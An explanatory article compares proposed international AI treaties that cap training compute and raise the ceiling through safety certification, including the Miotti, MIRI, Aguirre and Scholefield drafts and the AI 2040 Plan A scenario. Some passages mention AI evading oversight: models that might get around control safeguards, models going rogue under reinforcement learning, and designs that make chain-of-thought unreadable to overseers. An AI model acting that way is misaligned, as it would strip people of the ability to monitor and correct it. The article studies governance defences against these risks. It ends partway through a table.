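# AI treaties that cap capability by default and raise the cap through safety certification

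## What is a treaty that caps AI by default and unlocks through certification?

A treaty that caps AI by default is a proposed kind of international agreement whose parties would hold AI development below an agreed ceiling and go above it only after a safety review. The design has three parts: a ceiling, set in computing power or measured capability, that binds every party and every developer in its territory; a stated test for going higher; and a body that judges whether an applicant has passed. Without a test, the ceiling would move only when governments chose to move it, and without a shared body to judge the results, each state would certify itself. An unlock is a decision that lets one system, or all parties, go above the current ceiling.

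People who propose such treaties fear that developers will build AI systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control those systems. They also think competition between companies, and between the US and China, makes it very hard for anyone to slow down alone.

No treaty of this kind exists. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) identifies the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but that convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap AI capability. The existing proposals include treaty drafts that researchers have published since 2023, the plan that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out in *AI 2040* (July 2026), and the limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026).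 More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have petitioned the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Compute, training and limits

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while the speed of a cluster of chips is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the rate corresponds to the car's speed.

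An H100, an Nvidia chip that treaty drafters use as a yardstick, performs about 990 trillion operations a second, so sixteen of them running at full speed for a week perform roughly 10²² FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros). Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take the same chips about two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on this arithmetic. It would require states to keep every cluster larger than sixteen H100s in a monitored site, and a forbidden run on a smaller, hidden cluster would take far too long to finish.

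In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. In post-training, developers teach it to reason, act and follow instructions. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes compute. A treaty has to specify which stages' compute counts toward the cap, because engineers and lawyers have no agreed standard. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run. The EU's AI Act instead counts everything that enhances a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A cap on pretraining alone would not limit how much compute developers use in the later stages.

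A threshold is a measured level at which some duty begins, such as reporting or inspection. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is classed as having "systemic risk", and its developer has more duties to regulators. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither rule required developers to stop at its threshold. A ceiling is a threshold at which they must stop, and a tier is the band between two thresholds, with its own rules.

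Verification means checking that a party does what the treaty requires. Certification is a finding by an authorised reviewer that a system has met a stated safety standard, and it requires different people and evidence. An inspector can verify a compute limit without understanding the model. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, suggest comparing the leading chipmakers' production and sales records with the compute that each country has declared, and searching satellite images and electricity data for anything undeclared. These checks would not reveal whether a model trained openly on declared chips is likely to deceive its users. To judge that, the reviewer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

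Treaties of this kind pair a limit on training compute with a safety review because compute is much easier to check than a model's goals. Choussat and Khoja argue that US and Chinese inspectors could enforce limits on training now, with no new technology, if their governments let them in. But in 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, wrote that evaluations could not yet "act as a 'certification' function", as Scholefield and colleagues report. In August 2026 Choussat and Khoja still listed the tendency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make models go rogue as an open problem. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they limit compute instead. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing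 that states can only enforce a hard, unambiguous limit, which the abilities of unpredictable software can't provide. The compute limit therefore stays in place until the methods for judging models improve, even though it is an imperfect proxy for capability and becomes less reliable as algorithms get better.

### Three other ways to restrain development

Someone who accepts all this could still choose one of the main alternatives: a flat halt, licensing with no ceiling, or a conditional pause, in which development continues until a warning sign triggers a pause.

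| Regime | Starting position | Burden of proof | If reviewers cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap with certification | Nobody may go above the ceiling | The applicant must show that going higher is safe | The ceiling stays |
| Flat halt | Nobody may go above the ceiling | There is no test for an applicant to pass | The halt lasts until governments agree to end it |
| Licensing with no ceiling | Each large project needs its own licence | The applicant must show that this project is safe | This project waits, unless the law treats silence as consent |
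| Conditional pause | Development goes on | Whoever wants to stop it must show danger | Development goes on |

The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to a flat halt. It mentions conditions under which states might lift the restrictions, including a track record of years in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But it leaves the details of these conditions open, and a developer could not apply to show it had met them. Changes need consensus in a council that begins with the US and China, so the restrictions stay in place if the two disagree. Scher and colleagues argue against relying on regulators because nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. If they are right, a certification route would mainly add a risk of approving unsafe systems by mistake.

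In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, disagrees with Scher and colleagues. He distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves a further step once developers have reached suitable safety. He doubts that states could sustain a halt for decades, because many actors might defect and research on algorithms is hard to police. He also expects governments to be less willing to adopt a plan with no serious provision for approval. In his view, the restraint should apply again at each new level of capability, with standards that developers can meet. The disagreement is partly about politics and partly about whether a reviewer could tell a safe system from an unsafe one in time.

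Licensing is the most familiar of the alternatives, since aviation and medicines regulators already use it. In the domestic version that Carlsmith describes, a company submits a safety case to a government body that is not itself in the AI race, and may not proceed until that body approves. Competing companies don't have to merge or share their secrets. But licensing alone does not settle how far everyone may go in the meantime. A lenient office in one country can approve what a strict one elsewhere would refuse, and inspectors have no common number to check. A licensing law can still be a cap in effect, if it applies above a fixed amount of compute and the regulator has so far refused every application.

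A conditional pause reverses the burden of proof, because work continues until somebody finds a dangerous capability, or at least warning signs of it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form, in which safeguards Y must be in place if a model has capability X, and developers delay if they are not. In its worked example, the capability is giving advice that would help someone make and release a weapon of mass destruction. A developer may deploy a model that could give such advice only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract it, and may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

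Such a treaty therefore depends heavily on its tests. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise in their review, points out that if a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, it is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a bioweapon. So Righetti wants tests strong enough to persuade policymakers to intervene. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whom the review also covers, would instead require developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, though they concede that nobody can yet supply it in full.

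Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, but its wording leaves unclear who bears the burden of proof. Government safety institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. Yet states must pause development only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which shifts the burden to the institutes. The proposal includes no instructions for an institute that can't reach either conclusion.

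Given the current state of evaluation science, that middle case may well be the usual one, and the default then matters more than the test. Holding a ceiling while reviewers hesitate also delays whatever good the next systems would do. Carlsmith offers a rough calculation, which supposes that safe superintelligence would remove both a background death rate of 0.75% a year for individuals and a 0.1% yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe unrelated to AI. Delay is then worth it if each year cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation assumes a slowdown that works perfectly and has no side effects, so it supports waiting by default only to the extent that those assumptions hold.

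### An invented model in a three-tier treaty

All numbers in this example are invented. A developer has no obligations under the treaty for training runs below 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer must report the run beforehand and admit inspectors. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer must have a certificate from the treaty's review body before training. A company owns 100,000 chips that together perform 10²⁰ operations a second and wants to build a model called Heron.

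The first prototype takes 10²³ FLOP, about 17 minutes on the cluster, and the company doesn't have to report it to anyone. A mid-sized Heron takes 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over a day. The company reports the run, inspectors confirm that the declared chips ran the declared code for the declared time, and training goes ahead. The inspectors check only that the company complied with the treaty, not whether the model is safe.

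Full Heron needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 35 days of training. The run would cross the ceiling on the twelfth day, so the company has to apply before it starts. The full model does not exist yet, so the evidence in the safety case comes from the smaller version, but abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 were close to useless at arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way the tests are scored. Cautious reviewers might certify only the training run and ask for another safety case before release.

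If the reviewers split, the company may not begin the run, but it can keep selling mid-sized Heron and use it to collect better evidence. A flat halt would have given the company no way to apply. Licensing with no ceiling would also make the run wait, but a rival with a more lenient regulator might already be training an equally large model. A conditional pause would have let the run start at once, and a divided panel would have had no grounds to end it.

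### Permission for one system, or a higher ceiling for all

Suppose the company comes back with a stronger case and the reviewers accept it. The company trains Heron at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the ceiling for everyone else stays at 10²⁶. Some years later, the parties raise the ceiling to 10²⁷. From then on, any developer may train a model of Heron's size without a certificate, but with inspectors present.

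Both decisions are unlocks, but not all proposals distinguish between them. The draft by Scher and colleagues does. One clause lets its technical body change the compute limits for everyone, and another lets that body authorise particular activities, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appears to mean raising the limits for everyone when he says they "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

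The two decisions need different evidence. To approve one system, reviewers must learn a great deal about it and about how well its developer guards it, which may mean seeing trade secrets that a rival state would like to have. To raise the cap for everyone, they need grounds to believe that even the least careful developer under the treaty could work safely at the new level, and Heron's certificate would not establish that.

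Certifying a single system also affects competition differently from raising the ceiling. The certificate gives its holder a lead that others may not lawfully match until they earn their own. A rival that doubts it could pass the review therefore has a strong reason to push for a higher ceiling instead.

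## How do the treaty drafts set a ceiling and let it rise?

Most AI treaty drafts set a numerical ceiling, and three of those published since 2023 set it at 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. They contain far less detail about what would let the ceiling rise. Several drafts cover this in a single sentence, which often leaves unclear whether a developer could apply for permission to exceed the limit or would have to wait for governments to raise it for everyone.

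### A compute cap with an exempt consortium

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes two compute thresholds. States would ban all AI systems above the "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, including military ones. Developers of systems between the "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security, probabilistic risk assessment and third-party audits. The treaty would impose no compute-based safeguards below 10²¹ FLOP, though states could add their own.

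The ban covers possession and use as well as development. Miotti wrote no clause for existing models, so read literally, the ban would outlaw keeping any model already trained above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models as of mid-2025. Developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them, so anyone can hold a copy.

A single sentence in Article VI allows an international agency to lift the Moratorium Threshold if it acquires "compelling evidence that they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence. "They" seems to mean the agency, so the evidence would concern its own ability to build such systems, and a company could not apply for certification. The agency has not been created, and the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating it. Until they succeed, an annual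 conference in Geneva reviews the thresholds, but the draft gives it no voting rule or standard for its decisions.

Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of compute, and Miotti provided no way to end that ban. Even if the agency showed that it could build superintelligence safely and lifted the compute cap, every party would still have a duty to prevent anyone from building it. This looks like an oversight, perhaps because Miotti expected the thresholds to fall. The treaty's summary predicts that both will have to come down as algorithms improve.

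The treaty text exempts nobody, but a companion policy paper, *Taking Control*, which the same author wrote with Akash Wasil in 2023, includes an exemption. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as a proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, to develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP while everyone else stays below. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at a wide range of intellectual work.) The release clause makes more sense alongside this proposal, because a body working above the ceiling could produce the evidence for raising it. Without such a body, researchers would have to show that very large models are safe without training any.

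Two other proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review also exempt one body from the cap, but limit how far it may go. Under Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, only a joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and no one could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 250 times higher. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues define the bands by risk instead of compute. A joint international lab would develop systems whose risk is above a "tolerable" level, and no one could develop systems of "unacceptable" risk until adequate means of safety and control exist. With this kind of exemption, the cap restrains companies and individual governments while humanity continues to develop more capable AI through the joint project.

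### A ceiling that rises a little every day

A short outline posted on an online forum in 2023 sets out the clearest route for an applicant. Above a "Frontier" threshold, inspectors would have to oversee a training run while it happens. Above a higher "Horizon" threshold, nobody could start a run without special permission. To get it, the developer would have to convince a supermajority of an expert board that its safety mechanisms were adequate, and then the representatives of all the parties would have to agree. In the earlier example, the company behind Heron would take its safety case to this board, and a single government could still block permission.

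The outline has more detailed rules for runs between the two thresholds. Inspectors could not have any past or present conflict of interest with the developer. A fixed share of the run's compute would go to oversight, including tests for dangerous capabilities at various points in training. Inspectors could pause the run if the model looked too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer could appeal.

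Both thresholds would also rise slightly every day on a fixed schedule, so that the end of a pause would not bring a sudden jump in capability. A neutral international board of experts could quickly vote to lower them when a discovery made training more efficient. At a hypothetical rate of 0.1% a day, the ceiling would grow by 44% in a year and almost fortyfold in ten years, without anyone having to demonstrate safety. A developer whose application failed could wait for the ceiling to rise, so a certificate would save its holder some years. The scheme therefore works partly by limiting the pace of development, and only the experts' power to lower the thresholds ties the general ceiling to risk.

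The draft gives no number for either threshold, but it specifies how to count computation towards them. The total would cover all computation in a model's history since September 2021, including the training of any model that generated its training data. A multiplication of 8-bit numbers would count as 1 unit, one of 16-bit numbers as 1.2 and one of 64-bit numbers as 1.33. For the board's decision, the draft requires only that the safety case be "convincing".

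### Limits on size and on speed

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, so that systems become neither too powerful nor too fast. Its appendixes give example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for operation. The training limit is a thousand times Miotti's. The operating limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, which would take 116 days at full speed to reach the training limit.

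This is the only draft here with a speed limit. The limit closes a gap in the others, which would let a company train a model just below the ceiling and then run it on as many chips as it could buy. The definition still needs work because it measures the compute behind a series of outputs but approximates this by the speed of the whole cluster. That leaves it unclear how to treat a service that answers thousands of separate users at once.

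Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the chips. Any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The governor would receive data on what the chips are doing, along with requests for further computation. In principle, a cluster without permission stops working. Many of these controls could arrive as software updates to existing hardware, but Aguirre expects that robust ones would need new generations of chips. Scher and colleagues are more doubtful about remote checks with today's technology, arguing that owners could decline to install the update if inspectors don't know where the chips are.

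Keep the Future Human sorts systems below the ceiling into risk tiers according to whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. GPT-4 counts as strong only in generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, only in intelligence. Developers of systems strong in just one property face no requirements for training. If a system is strong in two, its developer must register the training, and national authorities must approve a safety case and independent audits before release.

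A system strong in all three is AGI by Aguirre's definition. A national authority must approve the developer's safety and security plan before training starts. Release requires a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level, along with controllability, resistance to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove. The top tier covers models that exceed either compute limit, whatever their other properties. Both training and release are listed as "Prohibited pending international agreed lift of compute cap".

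Certification in this scheme therefore applies only to systems under the cap. A company could present a safety case for an AGI trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, but not for one trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, however good its evidence, until the signatories raised the cap for everybody. No system is exempt from the cap. The "safe harbours" in the same appendices only protect developers of weaker, narrower or smaller systems from strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody proves it was at fault.

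An international agency would set the limits in discussion with the signatories. It could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if that seemed safe and advisable, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". This is the most demanding standard in any of the drafts, because a proof would have to rule out failures that tests might miss. But Aguirre mentions it only as an example, in a parenthesis, and does not specify what a proof would have to establish about a system or who would check it. The scheme in Keep the Future Human begins with a pause that the US government asks of companies, and the government may lift it for a reason unrelated to safety, namely that other countries refuse to take similar steps.

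### A halt whose end is outside the treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set the lowest ceiling relative to the models of their day, at 10²⁴ FLOP. When they published their agreement in November 2025, developers had already passed that level many times. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art that August, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and argues that this uncertainty is a reason to choose a low number.

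Many existing models are already above the ceiling, so the draft sets a separate limit for them. People may keep using these models, but may not give any of them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. The draft counts operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or as the plain total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher, so developers can't reduce the count by switching to a lower-precision format.

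For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would hand over its training code and give supervised access to its data. On-site inspectors from the US and China would each have to approve the run in writing, so either country could block the other's medium-sized models. The inspectors would check that the developer used only methods from an approved list, which tests compliance more than safety. The agreement's technical body could also pause a run if monitoring showed worrying capabilities or behaviour.

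Scher and colleagues would limit unmonitored clusters to sixteen H100s, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025. Parties would have 120 days to move anything larger into declared facilities. Owners could not get round the limit by linking smaller groups of chips, because any chips with a combined connection faster than 25 gigabits per second would count as one cluster. The draft would also restrict research on better training methods. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which would soon make a fixed compute limit ineffective.

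The articles have no comparable provision for ending the halt. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, and Article I forbids parties to develop superintelligence "by any means", with no end date or conditions. The parties could raise the compute threshold, but, as in Miotti's treaty, they would also have to amend the agreement before they could develop superintelligence. The clause that exempts activities such as medical technology requires only that the technical body's director-general deem them safe and that neither the US nor China veto this. The text has no test for "safe" here either.

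Scher and colleagues discuss when the halt should end in the explanatory part of their paper, which is not part of the treaty the parties would sign. They say the restrictions should last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Conditions for lifting them "may include" the years-long record of success in alignment research mentioned earlier, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution. Leaders might add conditions about problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. The paper does not specify how many years would be enough or whose consensus would count.

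The condition about a monitored project is partly circular, since the articles forbid the kind of development that such a project would presumably do. The project resembles MAGIC, but it would come at the end of the halt, while MAGIC would work above the cap from the start. An appendix lays out six stages. In the fifth, the world works on the problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence, and in the sixth it applies the solutions. There is no test for moving from the fifth stage to the sixth. Scher and colleagues republished the paper in conference proceedings in 2026 without changing the wording on when restrictions might end.

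The drafters have a reason for leaving the release conditions open. Experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, so five years might be enough or might fall well short, and the drafters would rather plan for a long halt that leaders can shorten later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also presents the text as one example of an agreement, which nobody expects to be complete, but the text still specifies the bandwidth between chips and the number of days for moving them. The drafters left other details for annexes but did not reserve one for the release conditions.

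### The same numbers under majority rule

The agreement is a later version of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The earlier draft has the same thresholds of 10²⁴, 10²³ and 10²² FLOP and the same limit of sixteen H100s. According to a note, sixteen is twice the number described in the book as clearly safe.

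The two texts differ mainly in who decides. In the book's treaty, an executive council of fifteen states oversees a new agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the parties elect the other ten. If the council cannot agree within 24 hours on a change to the thresholds, a majority of the members present and voting can pass it. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could raise the ceiling for the whole world, even if the US and China voted no. Scher and colleagues replaced this with a council that starts with only the US and China and gives each a veto.

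Under *If Anyone Builds It*, letting one kind of activity, such as medical AI, exceed 10²⁴ FLOP takes two thirds of the council, or ten votes. Raising the ceiling for all AI takes only a majority, although it calls for much broader evidence of safety. The drafters probably did not intend to make exemptions harder to pass than a general increase. They may have thought of threshold changes mainly as technical corrections, most of them downwards.

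Under the book's treaty, a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is approved automatically if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice, and member states can appeal against excessive delay. Because approval is automatic, overworked inspectors might let a run through by accident. The later agreement requires written approval, so they would delay the run instead.

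The book's treaty has less detail than its successor on how the halt could end. It too has unlimited duration, and the parties would meet every three years to review how it works. The preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which implies that conditions might change, but none of the articles describes what change would be enough to end the halt.

### A threshold that starts an audit

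The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues has no ceiling, so it avoids most of these problems. A developer that crosses the compute threshold may continue, but must accept audits. Government safety institutes, or other public bodies, would evaluate the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could examine the developer's security and management. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, states must make sure development pauses.

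The treaty doesn't give a number for the threshold. The institutes would set and revise it, decide how to calculate it, and could add measures other than compute. That leaves them wide discretion, since the proposals in the review put their thresholds for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. An error would matter less than under a cap, because a threshold set too low would send some harmless models through an audit, while a cap set too low would stop them altogether.

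Scholefield and colleagues allow no exemptions and explicitly decline to make one for an international research institute, so a body like MAGIC would face the same audits as a company.

Of the six texts, the proposal by Scholefield and colleagues comes closest to setting a numerical safety standard. Institutes may ask for a safety case showing that risks stay below quantified levels, as other dangerous industries must. This is modeled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of keeping the frequency of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year, but Scholefield and colleagues propose no equivalent figure for AI. They also don't say how a pause would end, or what happens if one country's institute finds a risk acceptable and another's does not.

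### What each draft fixes and what it lacks

| Draft | Ceiling and tiers below it | Condition for going higher | Who decides | Exempt | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP; safeguards from 10²¹ | "Compelling evidence" that the agency can build advanced AI safely | An agency that states have yet to create | Nobody in the treaty; a consortium in the companion paper | A meaning for "compelling"; an end to the separate ban on human-level AI |
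| Forum outline (2023) | "Horizon" threshold; inspectors above "Frontier" | A convincing safety case for one run; for everyone, the passage of time | Expert supermajority and all parties, for one run | Nobody | Both numbers; a standard for "convincing" |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second; registration from 10²⁵; risk tiers | Perhaps provable safety guarantees | International agency with the signatories | Nobody | What a proof must cover; a route for one applicant |
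| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of old models; approval from 10²² | Possible conditions, outside the articles | Technical body, with US and Chinese vetoes | Activities that the director-general deems safe | Any binding condition; a test for "safe" |
| If Anyone Builds It | The same numbers | None | Majority of a fifteen-member council | The same, by a two-thirds vote | Any condition at all |
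| Scholefield and colleagues | No ceiling; audits above a threshold | No permission needed unless auditors find unacceptable risk | Government safety institutes | Nobody | The threshold's number; a way to end a pause |

The ceilings are far more exact than the release conditions. Four of the five drafts with a ceiling give it a number, and the fifth, the forum outline, defines the unit but gives no number. None of the five has a release test that two reviewers could apply separately and expect to get the same answer. None includes a pass mark, a list of required evidence, or even a minimum number of years.

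The ceilings are exact numbers, but they may not be well founded. Scher and colleagues call their own figures guesses, and the ceilings in the table differ by a factor of a thousand. Governments that signed one of these texts would have a ceiling and, in most cases, a body with the power to move it, but no agreed test for doing so. This gap is understandable, because compute is much easier to measure than safety. But without a test, when the first developer or government asked to go higher, the decision would depend mostly on who had a vote or a veto.

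## How would the AI 2040 "Plan A" raise capability in steps?

The most detailed account of how a ceiling could rise under a US–China agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story by six authors at the AI Futures Project, including Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, the two governments agree in 2029 to stop a race between AI companies. They then let AI improve slowly enough that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project puts its arrival in 2030 without the deal.

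AI 2040 recommends Plan A but doesn't expect governments to adopt it. It does present the later events in its story as predictions of what would happen if they did. The plan is written as a story on the view that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable once somebody tries to write a plausible scenario in which they succeed. But a story has a weakness as a treaty design, because the governments in it can make wise decisions without any stated rule for making them. Critics have focused on those decisions.

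### A count of the chips and a stop to training

The deal begins with declared compute. The US and Chinese governments order chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check compliance. In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that the companies and factories involved are all in the US, China or countries that depend closely on them. Large data centres are hard to hide and sales records show where other chips went, so "Plan A" estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

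In 2029 companies also stop training new models for about six months. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, inspectors could enforce such a stop with compute declarations and site visits. They wouldn't need digital access to the clusters, so neither country would have to show the other its algorithms at this stage.

The first step is to resume training in January 2030. Before that, the participating governments, which the scenario calls the Consortium, must be confident in their defences against the theft of model weights, because a stolen model would give a secret project a head start and make misuse easier. AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), explains that the date is flexible, so the governments could stay paused until they were confident. But the plan relies on their eventually agreeing whether thieves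 could get at the weights, and the post lists this among the questions that need more research.

### Where companies may train

After the stop, companies may train new models only in R&D data centres. They still own and operate these centres, but build them together on campuses where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices log what each company does. Inference data centres, which serve customers, run only models from an approved list, and only those models' verified outputs may leave.

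The rules for running a model depend on its use. If people use AI to build robots or chip-making equipment, or for research relevant to engineered pandemics, the data centre must log what the AI does. Legal or medical work doesn't have to be logged, but only if it runs on models behind the frontier. AI systems that do AI research have to run inside the R&D centres under special controls, because they could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

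### What permits a step up, and how fast

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* requires the US and China to agree on a "capabilities schedule" that sets how far models may go, including which capabilities are too dangerous and when some risk is worth accepting. The two governments would also rule on particular algorithms, such as a new design that learns from less data but is easier to interpret. National regulators and outside risk assessors would review developers' safety cases for their models.

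The safety standard changes as models improve. Up to about the level of the best human experts, safety cases rest on control, meaning safeguards that would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. A developer can therefore pass without proving that its model has good goals. For superintelligence, the plan requires very high confidence in alignment, presumably because the model might get around the safeguards.

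Between steps, the Consortium tries to make most of the improvement come from larger training runs. Companies may look for better algorithms but must publish them, and the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Governments cap the growth of compute through tradable permits. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research group Forethought, puts the resulting growth in total compute at about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, or roughly 4.6-fold a year at first and a little under twofold a year afterwards. Plan A therefore uses permits to limit the pace of progress and the capabilities schedule to limit the level of capability, rather than setting a fixed ceiling in FLOP like those in the treaty drafts.

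Governments can also halt one line of research while the rest continues. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) quotes the scenario's example. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job. Safety cases then depend on studying a model before release, so a model that kept learning afterwards would undermine them. Chinese regulators consider the work acceptable, while American regulators and outside assessors want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other and bargain, and Xi agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too.

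### Five years at the level of top experts

Around 2035 the models reach what *AI 2040* calls "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as capable as the best human experts. The Consortium then stops nearly all further growth in capability. It has little time to do so, because in *AI 2040*'s default forecast superintelligence comes only two months after this level.

The pause limits how capable each system is, but the number of systems keeps growing. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe AI workers that are cheaper and faster than people and whose population doubles once or twice a year. In that scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. A reader commenting on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubts that such a pause could hold, and expects superintelligence within a few years regardless of the agreement, because millions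 of AIs would be working at the level of top experts.

Under Plan A, if safeguards can't contain expert-level AI, the world should stop at whatever lower level they can contain. If safeguards can contain it but alignment takes longer than expected, the pause should last longer. To make the stop hold, the plan also relies on two rules: AI researchers must stay inside monitored centres, and only models that are bad at AI research may be released. A failure of either rule would probably do more damage than one model slightly above the agreed level.

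In the story, the pause ends in 2040 because the world has gained enough confidence in alignment by then, so the date depends on research progress. One author, replying to readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement, expects that progress to come largely from time. Many people would have access to roughly human-level AIs for many years and would, the author hopes, work out how to align those AIs' successors. The author also agrees that making AIs competent enough at philosophy to take over humanity's hardest decisions may be very difficult, and regrets that the group didn't write more about it.

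### Why the research has to be public

Plan A requires frontier training centres to publish nearly all their research. Architectures, training methods and alignment techniques are among the examples listed on 80,000 Hours' page for the Kokotajlo interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Model weights, some datasets and some training settings would stay secret. Outsiders could buy compute inside an R&D centre, run experiments on partly trained models and see as much as the company's own researchers can.

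To protect the weights, each centre would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and copy all of it to a public database. At that speed, a thief using all the bandwidth would need nearly twelve days to steal a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

This openness is mainly meant to improve decisions about safety cases. If research stayed secret, a few officials would make those decisions, and the only experts with up-to-date knowledge would work for the companies under review. Rival companies could check each other and would gain from exposing each other's recklessness, but they would all still be biased against industry-wide rules. With publication, academics, courts and foreign critics can look for flaws in the same evidence, so nobody has to rely on a single certifier. Publication also makes cheating riskier, because a company might learn to outwit a small,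 overworked team of auditors but couldn't predict what analyses the public would run on its logs.

Publication also reduces the reward for discovering dangerous techniques. Many researchers think a model is safer when people can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Each company still has a reason to explore designs that would make this reasoning unreadable, in case a competitor does so first. If everyone had to publish, competitors would copy the new design at once, and the company would have given up some safety for no lasting advantage. If audits were secret instead, the company would again have an incentive to explore such designs, and it would also have a reason to persuade regulators that its design was harmless.

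The drawback is that secret projects can also read the research. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares four options and gives what it calls very rough estimates of leakage.

| Option | Who can examine the research | New training runs | Algorithmic progress that leaks |
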